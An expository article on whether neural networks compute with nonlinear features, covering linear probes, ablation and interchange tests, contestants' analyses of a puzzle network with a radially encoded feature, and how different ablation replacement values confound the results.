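# Do neural networks compute with nonlinear features? Ablation tests and how compression confounds them

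## What nonlinear features are and what it means to compute with them

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the result to the next layer. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, h.

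A feature is a property of the input that a layer's activation vectors encode, such as whether a sentence mentions Monday or a picture contains fur. The way the vectors encode such properties is the layer's representation. Much research on the insides of networks assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors and that h moves along that direction when the feature is present. Some properties may take a form that no single direction captures, such as the distance of h from a central point. These are nonlinear features, and a network could contain them without computing with them.

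Researchers study nonlinear features with two basic tools, probes and ablation. A probe is a small model trained to read a feature from an activation vector h. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of h and adds a constant, while a nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also compute nonlinear functions of the entries, such as products. In an ablation, the researcher removes or overwrites part of the activations, runs the remaining layers, and measures the change in the output.

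The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this field. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the linear representation hypothesis, describes the term as hard to define and considers three working definitions without committing to any. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that turns some subset of inputs into a list of numbers. Other researchers use the word for the directions that an automatic decomposition method finds, or for the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses it broadly, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in a representation or change by editing the representation. This broad definition suits tests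 for nonlinearity because it doesn't assume how the network encodes a feature.

### Linear features, in one dimension and in several

In a linear representation, as Elhage and colleagues define it, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and features with values x₁, x₂ and so on produce

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), identified two properties that make a representation linear. Under "Composition as Addition", the contributions of features that occur together add up. Under "Intensity as Scaling", a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. Olah thought earlier descriptions of "features as directions" had conflated two claims, that features behave linearly and that each is one-dimensional. He considered the linear behaviour much more important, because most existing methods can adapt if some features need several dimensions,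 whereas the field is "back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling fail.

The days of the week show the difference. Number them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, give day k the angle θ = 2πk/7, and let the layer encode it as

h = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

where u and v are two fixed perpendicular directions. The seven days now sit on a circle. One direction is not enough to hold them in this arrangement (along u, Tuesday and Sunday land on exactly the same spot), but the code is still linear. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, each scale a fixed direction, and the two contributions add. A linear probe with two outputs recovers both.

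Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models. They call these circles linear because each lies within a low-dimensional flat subspace, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They also give a criterion for when several dimensions belong together. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and a code with one slot for each dog breed might split in the second. A circle can't be split in either way, because each value of cos θ allows at most two values of sin θ.

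### Why distance from a centre is different

Suppose a layer's activation vectors are points in a plane, some on a ring of radius 1 around the origin and the others on a ring of radius 2, and the feature is the radius. A linear probe computes w·h + c, with fixed weights w and a constant c. Every point h on a ring has an opposite point −h on the same ring, and the probe's outputs for the two points average to c. This is true of both rings, so no choice of w makes the probe give one value on the inner ring and another on the outer ring. A nonlinear probe that adds the squares of the two coordinates gives 1 on the inner ring and 4 on the outer ring.

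The encoding also fails the test of addition. Adding a fixed vector to h can't move every point on the inner ring to the outer one, because the outward direction is different at each point.

Yet the two coordinates of the plane are linear features of this same layer, and only the radius is not. The same thing happens in the weekday circle. On Olah's account, a fainter mention of a day lies on the same ray, closer to the centre. The strength of the mention, regardless of the day, is therefore a distance from the centre, which no linear probe can read across all seven days. Olah tentatively proposed a third condition for linear representations, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, and suspected that it might be needed for multi-dimensional features.

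### The answer depends on which variables are listed

Let a and b each equal −1 or +1, and suppose a layer encodes them as h = a·u + b·v. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, and the product ab is +1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two. By the same averaging argument as for the rings, any linear probe has the same average output on both pairs, so the product is a nonlinear feature of this layer.

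Now suppose the layer has a third direction, w, and the vectors are h = a·u + b·v + ab·w. A linear probe along w reads the product without error. If the features are a and b, the representation is nonlinear, because the last term is not a sum of scaled copies of a and b. If ab also counts as a feature, the same activations are a linear representation. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that even their own examples of nonlinear codes can be considered linear "with more exotic features".

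This has already misled researchers once. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a language model on move lists from the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe could recover the state of every square, while linear probes for black and white stones did badly, so the model's representation of the board looked nonlinear. Olah suggested that the model might be encoding a different set of features linearly, and Neel Nanda, in a comment printed with *Toy Models of Superposition*, reported finding them. The model plays both sides in turn, and it encodes whether a stone belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes are 62–75% accurate for black against white and 99% accurate for "mine" against "yours". If black is +1 and white is −1, "mine" is the colour of the stone times the colour of the player to move, which has the same form as the product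 ab.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat re-description as a choice of which translations of a network's variables to allow before looking for an algorithm in them. The claim that a network holds some variable is substantive if we allow only rotations, but if we allow every reversible function, we can always re-describe a curved code as a straight one. So a claim that a feature is nonlinear can be tested only if the variables are fixed beforehand.

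### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Lee and colleagues count 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025, and show that the papers use it for different hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues' version is that networks represent features as directions. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, split the hypothesis into a strong form, that all the features a network uses are linear, and a weak form, that some are. Smith considers the strong form much more speculative. Finding a single nonlinear feature that a network uses would refute it, but no observation could refute the weak form, which allows any given feature to be nonlinear.

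Park and colleagues (2024) give a version that starts from pairs of inputs differing in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It claims that the differences between the vectors for each pair lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They prove that these claims are connected, though only for a network's last layer.

Lee and colleagues' own proposal fixes everything that the earlier versions left loose: the model, the layer, the data D, the feature y(x), a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

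E[ ℓ( W·h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

where the average E runs over inputs x from D. They call this representation formation. Representation use is a separate claim: given such a linear representation, a specified edit to h must produce the matching change in the model's output.

The proposal is clearly more useful than the slogans for studying nonlinear features, but it has two gaps. First, its formation clause tests whether a linear probe can read a feature, while Olah's properties describe how the network writes it. Suppose a network represents a single number z as h = z·u + z²·v. A linear probe along u reads z exactly, so z passes as linear, even though the vectors trace a curve and the second term is not a multiple of z. Second, the use clause applies only to features that have already passed as linear, so it provides no standard for showing that a network uses a nonlinear one.

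### Nonlinear codes and nonlinear operations

Whether a layer encodes a feature nonlinearly is a separate question from whether the next layer does something nonlinear with it. Elhage and colleagues expect almost all features to be nonlinear functions of the input. They hypothesize only that the map from feature values to the activation vector is linear.

A network can compute the product ab when a and b, each 1 or −1, have their own directions. Their sum is 2, 0 or −2, so ab = |a + b| − 1. Two ReLU units compute the absolute value, since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), and the network can write the result along a new direction. The operation is nonlinear, but the features are encoded linearly before and after it. Similarly, adding two angles on the weekday circle uses the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which multiplies coordinates that are all linear features.

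A linear operation can also read a nonlinear code. If h = z·u + z²·v, the code is nonlinear in z, yet a later layer can read z² with a weighted sum along v. The rings need nonlinearity in both the code and the operation that reads it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such codes will generally be inefficient for networks, since retrieving the information takes additional layers. Because the code and the operation can differ in linearity, replacing a nonlinear layer with a linear one only tests whether the operation must be nonlinear. If performance drops, the features going into that layer may still have been linear.

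### Four claims and the evidence each needs

"The network computes with a nonlinear feature" can mean four things, each stronger than the last: the information is present in the activations, later layers read it, they read it in its nonlinear form, or no network could do the task without that form. A successful nonlinear probe is evidence only for the first.

Probes need controls even when they are used only to test whether a property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise, and that any probe may detect a correlate of the intended property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A nonlinear probe can also compute the property itself. If it is trained to predict ab from h = a·u + b·v, it will succeed because it does the multiplication, even if the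 network never multiplies a by b. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes more generally that a deterministic model's activations hold no information that the complete input lacked. It therefore treats baselines that try to reconstruct the property from existing information as part of the claim.

To show that later layers read the information, a researcher has to intervene. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. To test for an effect, the paper uses interchange interventions, which copy some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that some location holds the sum of the first two. We run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace that location's activations with those from a run on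 (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the corresponding prediction should hold for every other pair of inputs.

In trained networks, too, probe accuracy can be a poor guide to what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, a type of image network, that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but swapping activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps at those positions flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that probes had identified and similarly found that probe accuracy need not track how much a task depends on that information. Removing information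 this way is informative only if it removes all of the targeted property and leaves unrelated information intact.

None of this shows which form the later layers use. In h = z·u + z²·v, copying the whole vector from one run to another copies both terms. If the output changes to match, the later layers may still be using only the linear term z·u. The researcher has to remove the quadratic term alone and see whether performance falls. The edited vectors may also be unlike any the network normally produces, which could itself hurt performance, so the ablation needs a comparison edit of similar size. This is a demanding standard, and in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation realised a causal variable.

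Necessity is harder still. An ablation reveals what one trained network came to depend on, and another training run on the same task might have settled on a linear code. To show that the task requires the nonlinear form, one needs either a proof or networks trained without access to that form which consistently do worse. The answer can also turn on how much room the layer has. Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

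t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first digit after the decimal point gives x to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y. If only one dimension is available, even a smoothed version of this code reconstructs x and y with less error than a linear code that keeps one of them or their average. If the layer has a second dimension, x and y can each have their own direction and be reconstructed without error, so this code is unnecessary.

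## A small network with a known nonlinear feature

Trying these tests on a network known to have a nonlinear feature shows what they can detect. One such network comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 contest by BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Contestants received a small trained network that predicts eight yes/no features of a short text. After a particular layer, seven of these features each have their own direction, but the eighth does not. Contestants had to find the eighth feature, explain its geometry, and train a network with an even stranger encoding.

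BlueDot's page gives neither the answer nor the training procedure, so the results in this section come from contestants' forum write-ups. The networks were all built or trained to have a nonlinear feature, so the results can show what the tests detect, but not how common such features are.

### The feature without a direction

The network starts with MiniLM, a frozen pretrained sentence encoder that turns each text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network with ReLUs then produces eight separate probabilities. Six are for whether the text mentions a number, a colour, food, a country, a person or a body part, one is for whether it is a question, and one is for which of two sentiments it expresses. A text can have several of these properties at once. For example, "Do people eat rice in Japan?" is a question that mentions food and a country. This section is about the third layer, whose activation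 vector h has 64 entries after the ReLU.

One solver trained a linear probe on h for all eight features and repeated the fit with ten seeds. The probe's accuracy was about 0.97 to 1.00 on seven of them. On country it averaged about 0.445, slightly worse than guessing, and reversing its answers would raise that only to 0.555. Yet the network itself has an accuracy of 0.964 on country, and a nonlinear probe on h reached 0.967. The ten seeds vary only the probe, and there is only one puzzle network, so these figures don't show what a second training run would have produced.

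A second solver tested whether country was a combination of the other labels, which would have explained its odd form. The solver took all 21 pairs of the other seven features and combined each pair with AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true). The best of the 63 combinations matched country on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than chance.

The third layer's ReLU removes the linear code for country. Before the ReLU, a linear probe can still read country well. Nearly all of that signal is in 53 of the 64 neurons, which have negative values for almost every sentence. A linear probe on those 53 alone reaches 0.981, while one on the other 11 reaches only 0.476. The ReLU sets these negative values to zero, leaving about 11 neurons that still vary. The first solver suspected that the network had been trained against a linear probe at exactly this layer, which would explain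 why the linear code is removed so cleanly.

### A bullseye in two dimensions

To find what was left, the solver trained a nonlinear probe that projected h onto k learned directions and predicted country from those k numbers alone. With k = 2 it reached 0.973, as good as the probe that used all 64 entries. An earlier attempt with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the activations vary most, had produced only a cloud of points with no visible structure, because the other seven features also spread the points out.

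The two learned directions met at 61° and had unequal lengths, which distorts distances. The solver replaced them with perpendicular directions of equal length in the same plane. In the corrected picture, sentences that mention a country form four small clusters near a centre, and the others lie farther out. The angle around the centre predicts food with 0.983 accuracy and sentiment with 0.980, but country with only 0.463. The distance from the centre predicts country with 0.948 accuracy.

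This resembles the two rings in the previous section. Before the ReLU, the distance already predicts country with an accuracy of 0.931, so the network held both a linear copy and a radial copy, and the ReLU removed the linear one.

The choice of plane matters. The second solver tried the length of the whole activation vector and got an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Country sentences have shorter vectors on average, but the other features also affect the length, which makes it a less reliable way to identify country sentences.

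### Whether the network uses the distance

So far, this evidence shows only that the information is present. To test whether the later layers use it, the first solver moved h to points all over the plane, kept the other 62 dimensions fixed, and ran the rest of the network. The network outputs "country" for points inside an elliptical region around the centre and "no country" for points outside it.

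The solver then moved each sentence's point towards or away from the centre without changing its angle. Inward moves flipped the network's country answer for 82.1% of sentences without a country, and outward moves flipped it for 99.2% of sentences with one. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6–1.2% of cases. Inward moves may have worked less often because the region is an ellipse, so a point can be fairly close to the centre and still lie outside the region on its narrow side.

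This plane came from the most accurate two-dimensional probe, but the network might use a different one. The solver therefore computed the gradient of the network's country output with respect to h for each sentence. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to h alters the output fastest, and computing it requires no probe or labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients across sentences. The plane formed by those two dimensions had an overlap of 0.757 with the probe's plane, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. Other accurate probes scored between 0.68 and 0.76 and weaker ones around 0.33, so the choice of seed alone can tilt the probe's plane considerably.

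The chance level of 0.18 is too low a baseline. Chance overlap between two planes in n dimensions is roughly √(2/n), which gives 0.18 for n = 64. But only about 11 neurons still vary after the ReLU, and if both planes lie mostly among those, chance overlap is about 0.43. The measured overlap of 0.757 is still well above that. It may understate the agreement, because the gradient can point partly along neurons that are almost always zero, while the activations barely vary in those directions.

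As a last check, the solver ablated the probe's plane by replacing every sentence's position in it with the average position, leaving the other 62 dimensions unchanged. This lowered the network's accuracy on country to 0.501, but lowered its accuracy on each of the other seven features by no more than about two points. Food and sentiment can be read from the angle in this plane, so the layer must also have usable copies of them elsewhere.

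The ablation doesn't establish the solver's conclusion that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane. In a bullseye, the average position is near the centre, where the network predicts "country". If it now makes that prediction for every sentence, it will be right about half the time, because about half the sentences mention a country. A weaker copy elsewhere could still shift the output without ever changing the prediction. The solver could have checked for one by testing whether the output after the ablation still ranked country sentences above the rest.

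Even so, the radial edits are strong evidence that this network computes with a nonlinear feature, because they change the distance, keep the angle, and flip the one answer that the distance is supposed to control. They don't show that the task requires such a feature, since the network had a linear copy of country just before the ReLU and could have kept using it.

### How the next layer turns distance into a direction

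The next layer has to convert distance into something that a weighted sum can read. The solver found that its 16 most important units for country all work in roughly the same way. If p is the point's position in the plane, each unit computes

ReLU(a·p − c)

where a is a direction pointing outwards and c is a threshold. The unit stays at zero on one side of a line across the plane and rises steadily on the other side. The 16 lines face outwards in different directions around the bullseye, so a point near the centre activates few of the units and a distant point activates several of them strongly.

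Four units are enough to show the principle. Let them point right, left, up and down, with thresholds of zero. For a point (x, y), they add up to

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) = |x| + |y|

This sum is zero at the centre and grows in every direction. It only roughly measures distance, because at distance 1 it equals 1 along the axes and 1.41 on the diagonals. With 16 evenly spaced directions, the variation would shrink to about 2%. The puzzle network's units are spread unevenly, so the region where it outputs "country" is an ellipse instead of a circle.

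After the units have done this, a large total means "no country" and a small one means "country", so country has a direction again. A third write-up measured linear probe accuracy across the layers and found this pattern, with 0.99 in the second layer, 0.43 in the third and 0.96 in the fourth. Probing only the second and fourth layers would have missed the drop in the third.

### Three descriptions of the same code

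The second solver described country as a magnitude along the food direction, and the third write-up described it as an XOR with food, rather than as a bullseye.

The second solver had fitted a quadratic probe, which scores a vector x by

xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

after reducing h to its eight main components. Its AUC was 0.973. The matrix A shows how the score curves along each axis. One axis dominated, with a coefficient of −8.47 against −2.58 for the next, so the score drops as a point moves away from zero along that axis in either direction. The axis lay close to the direction along which a linear probe reads food (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.87). The squared position along the food direction, with nothing else, predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. On this account the sign of the position tells the network whether the text mentions food, and its size whether it mentions a country.

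In the third write-up, the solvers looked for the axis that separates country from non-country sentences among texts with the same food label. They then multiplied each sentence's position on that axis by +1 or −1, depending on whether the sentence mentioned food. A linear probe's accuracy at reading country then rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

An idealised version of the four clusters shows how the descriptions fit together. Let f, s and c stand for food, sentiment and country, each +1 or −1, with c = +1 when the text mentions a country. Let u and v be perpendicular directions, and suppose

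h = m·(f·u + s·v), where m = 1 for texts with a country and m = 2 for the rest

The country texts now sit at the corners of a small square and the others at the corners of a larger one. The distance from the centre is m√2. The position along u is f·m, and its magnitude is m. Multiplying f·m by the food label also gives m, because f² = 1. All three procedures recover the same number. Since m = 1.5 − 0.5c, the formula can also be written as

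h = 1.5·(f·u + s·v) − 0.5·(cf·u + cs·v)

The first bracket is linear in the features. The second is the nonlinear part of this code and contains only products of country with food and with sentiment. The next section gives the general formula for this part. "XOR with food" refers to these products. It doesn't mean that the country label is itself an XOR of food and some other label, a possibility the 63 comparisons rule out.

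The accounts disagree about whether the second dimension matters, but the bullseye is the best of the three descriptions of the computation because the later layers use both dimensions. If they used only the magnitude along one axis, the region where the network answers "country" would be an endless strip. In the first solver's edits, the region was a closed ellipse, and the gradients also spread over two dimensions. The second solver's conclusion that all the information lies on the food axis may still be true of what a probe can recover. One coordinate is enough to read country in the idealised version, and a probe restricted to a single learned direction reached 0.947 in the real network.

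The XOR account also includes an interchange intervention using distributed alignment search, a method that looks for directions along which swapping activations between two runs changes the output as predicted. Swapping a single coordinate reportedly flips the network's country answer. This doesn't favour the one-dimensional account, because a point can also enter or leave an ellipse by moving along one axis.

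### Shapes that a network holds but ignores

The clearest example of a nonlinear feature that is present but unused came from the contest's last task, which was to train a network with a stranger code. One contestant chose the geometry in advance and reserved three of the layer's 64 channels for it. In one network, these channels had to hold points on a sphere, with a smaller radius for country sentences. In a second network, they had to hold points in a tube around one turn of a helix, with country sentences nearer the tube's core.

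The contestant trained the networks to do the original task while placing each class at its assigned radius. The first measurement after training was a shape probe, a fixed formula that predicts country from the radius alone. The second was an edit that overwrote the three channels with typical country points, then with typical non-country points, and recorded the difference in the country logit (the output before conversion to a probability).

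| Network | Training | Shape probe (AUC) | Linear probe on the whole layer (AUC) | Effect of the edit (logit) | Average over all eight features (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Shape only | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.019 | 0.9962 |
| Sphere | Later layers pushed to use the shape | 0.9997 | 0.5743 | 3.08 | 0.9799 |
| Sphere | Country also suppressed in the other 61 channels | 0.9997 | 0.6204 | 3.50 | 0.9674 |
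| Helix | Shape only | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.039 | 0.9949 |
| Helix | Later layers pushed to use the shape | 0.9940 | 0.6710 | 1.90 | 0.9739 |
| Helix | Country also suppressed in the other 61 channels | 0.9927 | 0.5992 | 2.69 | 0.9576 |

After the first kind of training, the shape probe read country almost perfectly from both networks, but editing the shape had almost no effect. A change of 0.019 in the logit moves a probability of 50% by less than half a percentage point. The later layers got country from the other 61 channels, where it was just as easy to read.

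The contestant then added a penalty for edits to the three channels that failed to change the country output. The contestant also trained the later layers further to read the shape, partly with the other 61 channels fixed at their average values, and trained a linear probe alongside the network while adjusting the network's weights to make that probe fail. The effect of the edit rose to 3.08 for the sphere, enough to raise a probability from 18% to 82%, and to 1.90 for the helix. The shape probe's score hardly changed, so that probe alone could not have distinguished the network that used the shape from the one that did not.

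The size of this rise is not independent evidence, because the new training rewarded almost the same response that the edit measures. The tests on the final networks are more convincing. Swapping the three channels between real sentences with and without a country shifted the country logit by 4.4 for the sphere and 7.2 for the helix, about 92 and 128 times the average shift in the other outputs. Setting the three channels to zero for every sentence cut the country AUC to 0.53 and 0.57. AUC depends only on how the outputs rank the sentences, so a network that always answered "country" would still score well if it were more confident on real country sentences. These ablations are therefore stronger evidence than the puzzle network's 0.501 that the later layers get little information about country from anywhere else.

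The write-up gives one value for each network and stage, with no spread, so each figure appears to come from a single training run. The differences between 0.02 and 3 are too large for this to matter much. Smaller differences, such as the one suggesting that the helix is harder to learn than the sphere, could easily change with another seed.

Other contestants also found that a linear copy tends to survive beside the nonlinear one. The XOR account describes storing sentiment as a ring, with one class at the centre and the other around it, in two reserved dimensions of the difference between the third and fourth layers' activation vectors. A linear probe on those two dimensions failed, but the full difference still carried sentiment linearly. The account also describes an attempt to put the ring in the third layer itself. Distance from the centre predicted sentiment there with 0.98 accuracy,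 but a linear probe on the whole layer still reached 0.93.

The second solver got better results by training directly against a linear probe, without prescribing any shape. This lowered the linear AUC for country to 0.519, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974. The country texts formed two clumps, with the other texts in a band between them. When the solver added a term to pull the country texts into two discs, they merged into one cloud and the linear AUC rose to 0.650.

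The solver who found the bullseye built a code for country that has no fixed location. Three other features (question, number and colour) determine which of eight reserved neurons holds the country value, and a partner neuron holds the opposite value. A linear probe on the layer scores 0.636 for country, and a quadratic probe scores about 0.99. Rewriting the selected pair flips the network's country answer 94.5% of the time, and setting all eight neurons to neutral values reduces country accuracy to 0.503. These two results suggest that the network uses the code as designed. But rewriting pairs that the other features had not selected, which should have had no effect, still flipped the answer 28.7% of the time.

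## Removing the nonlinear part of a representation

Contestants could edit the nonlinear codes in the puzzle networks because they knew where the codes were, which nobody knows for most networks. A more general method starts from a list of features, measures how much of a layer's activity a linear code for those features can explain, and removes the additional activity that a nonlinear code explains.

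### Three parts of an activation vector

Let z be the values of the listed features for one input. The activation vector splits into three parts:

h = (b + Wz) + g(z) + e

The first part, b + Wz, is the linear fit. It starts from a constant vector b and adds one fixed direction for each listed feature, scaled by that feature's value. These directions are the columns of the matrix W. The nonlinear part, g(z), is the average activation vector of all inputs with feature values z, minus the linear fit. The remainder, e, is the difference between this input's activation vector and that average. It contains noise and any features missing from the list.

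For example, suppose z is a single number that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and one entry of h averages 0, 1 and 4 for these values. The best-fitting straight line is 2z − 1/3, so g is 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. If an input with z = 2 has the value 4.5 in that entry, its e is 0.5.

Because the line minimises the squared error, g averages to zero across the data and is uncorrelated with every listed feature. By construction, e averages to zero for each value of z. The variances of the three parts therefore add up to the variance of h, so a researcher can calculate what share of the layer's variance is nonlinear in z.

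That share depends on the data and on which features z lists. If z in the example were only ever 0 or 1, a line would pass through both averages and g would be zero, so a single yes/no feature can never have a nonlinear part by itself. In the idealised bullseye from the previous section, texts with and without a country have the same average position, at the centre. If z lists only country, Wz and g are therefore both zero, and the whole code ends up in e. The code appears in g only when z also lists food and sentiment, which determine the angle. A finding that g is zero applies only to the features listed, and if nobody knows what determines the angle, this method will miss the radius.

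### Estimating the parts

When z takes few values, the researcher can average the activations of many inputs for each combination of values. Eight yes/no features already give 256 combinations, so for longer lists, or for continuous features, the researcher can instead train a small network to predict h from z, which estimates the same averages. An ordinary linear regression of h on z gives b and W, and subtracting the linear fit from the averages gives g.

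Noise in the averages ends up in the estimate of g. An average over n inputs retains about 1/n of the variance of e. If e accounts for 90% of the variance in h and g for 5%, averaging ten inputs per combination leaves noise equal to about 9% of the variance in h, nearly twice as much as g. It is therefore safer to estimate g on one set of inputs and run the ablation on another.

The researcher should then estimate g again on the edited activations. If it is not close to zero, the later layers may still be using what the edit missed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) raises the same problem for ablations that delete a few directions. The quantity of interest survived the deletion in its pretrained models, so a small drop in performance would have reflected how many directions the researchers cut rather than how the model represents the quantity.

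To remove the nonlinear part, the researcher subtracts the estimate of g(z) from h. The averages are needed because the regression's residual is g + e, which contains every feature missing from the list as well as the nonlinear part. Replacing h with the regression's prediction, b + Wz, would delete both. In the puzzle network, with food, sentiment and country listed, it would delete the directions for question, number, colour, person and body part. Those five outputs would fail, although the layer encodes all five features linearly. In a language model, any list covers a tiny fraction of the features, so the same mistake would make almost every layer look nonlinear.

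### The runs to compare

The experiment runs the later layers on five versions of each activation vector:

- intact: h as it is
- without g: h − g(z)
- without Wz: h with Wz replaced by its average, keeping g and e
- without both
- control: h plus a random change as long as g(z)

The first four runs show which parts the later layers depend on.

| Without g | Without Wz | Without both | Likely explanation |
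|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | Loss | Same loss | Later layers use the linear part and ignore g |
| Loss | No loss | Same loss | Later layers use g and ignore the linear part |
| Loss | Loss | Larger loss | Later layers use both |
| No loss | No loss | Loss | Either part is enough |
| No loss | No loss | No loss | Later layers use neither, or get the features from elsewhere |

Only the run that removes both parts distinguishes the last two rows. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes this kind of redundancy in a small network that classifies digits. Removing two particular units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because after a single removal the other unit still represented the necessary features.

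The control shows how much damage an edit of this size does regardless of its content, and the result depends on the type of random change. Evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders, models that rebuild each activation vector from a small number of learned directions. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee replaced a language model's activations with these imperfect reconstructions, which changed its predictions significantly more than random changes with the same error size did. However, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found no such gap when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. Most directions in a large layer probably have little effect on later layers, so a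 control that uses a purely random direction understates the damage. A fairer control uses the difference between two real vectors, rescaled to the length of g(z).

### A worked example

For example, suppose a layer has three entries, h = (a, b, ab), where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. From here on, b is a feature, and the constant in the linear fit is zero. The task is to output ab. If the listed features are a and b, the linear fit is (a, b, 0), the nonlinear part is (0, 0, ab), and e is zero.

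Three networks can share this layer and solve the task in different ways. The first uses the third entry, h₃. The second recomputes the product from the other two entries as |h₁ + h₂| − 1, the formula from the first section. The third averages these two results. All three networks make no errors before the layer is edited. The table gives the mean squared error after each edit. The control is a change in a uniformly random direction, chosen because its error is easy to calculate in three dimensions.

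| Network | Without g | Without Wz | Without both | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads h₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Recomputes ab | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Averages both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Removing g breaks the network that reads h₃, since its output becomes 0 for every input. The same edit doesn't affect the recomputing network, although a probe would find the same information in both. A drop in performance after removing Wz doesn't show that the computation is linear, since the recomputing network needs Wz but applies a nonlinear operation to a and b.

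In the averaging network, removing both routes raises the loss by more than the two single removals combined (1.25 against 0.75), so each route partly compensates when the other is removed. With only g removed, the output is ab/2, which still has the right sign for every input. A researcher who counted only correct signs would therefore see no effect (a later section covers the choice of units). A random change raises the loss as much as removing g does, even though half the network's answer comes from g. So a loss equal to the control's doesn't settle whether the network uses g, though a loss well above it is good evidence that it does.

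An interchange intervention can distinguish the three networks. The researcher replaces g(z) with the nonlinear part from another input whose product is a′b′. The first network's output becomes a′b′, the second's stays at ab, and the third's moves halfway from ab to a′b′. These predictions are more specific than a fall in performance, and ordinary damage is unlikely to produce the same results.

### What to put in place of the removed part

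Removing a component of a representation means replacing its value with another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common choices. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average. Resample ablation copies its value from a randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation copies the value from a matched input that differs only in what matters for the task, such as the same sentence with other names. The paper's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that gives the lowest loss and searches for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

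They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one, or as one unlike any in its training data. A measure of importance should include only the harm from deletion. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values don't depend on the input, so they all delete all of the information that the replaced part carried about it. If one of them does more harm than another, the difference must come from spoofing. The best constant can't do worse than resampling, because the expected loss from resampling is an average of the losses from many possible constants.

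In the recomputing network, for example, setting the first two entries to their mean, zero, makes the network output |0| − 1 = −1 every time, for a squared error of 2. Setting both to 0.5 makes it output 0, for an error of 1, the lowest any constant output can achieve. So half the loss measured under mean ablation came from spoofing. Mean replacement in the puzzle network had the same problem, because the average point lay in the region that means "country".

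The difference can be much larger in a real model. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLP blocks (the two kinds of component in a transformer layer) of the language model GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences with the name of the recipient, as when Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives an apple to John. They measured loss against the intact model's own predictions. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. So most of what the older methods measured on this task was spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal constant may itself insert some false information, because every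 value a component can take may convey something.

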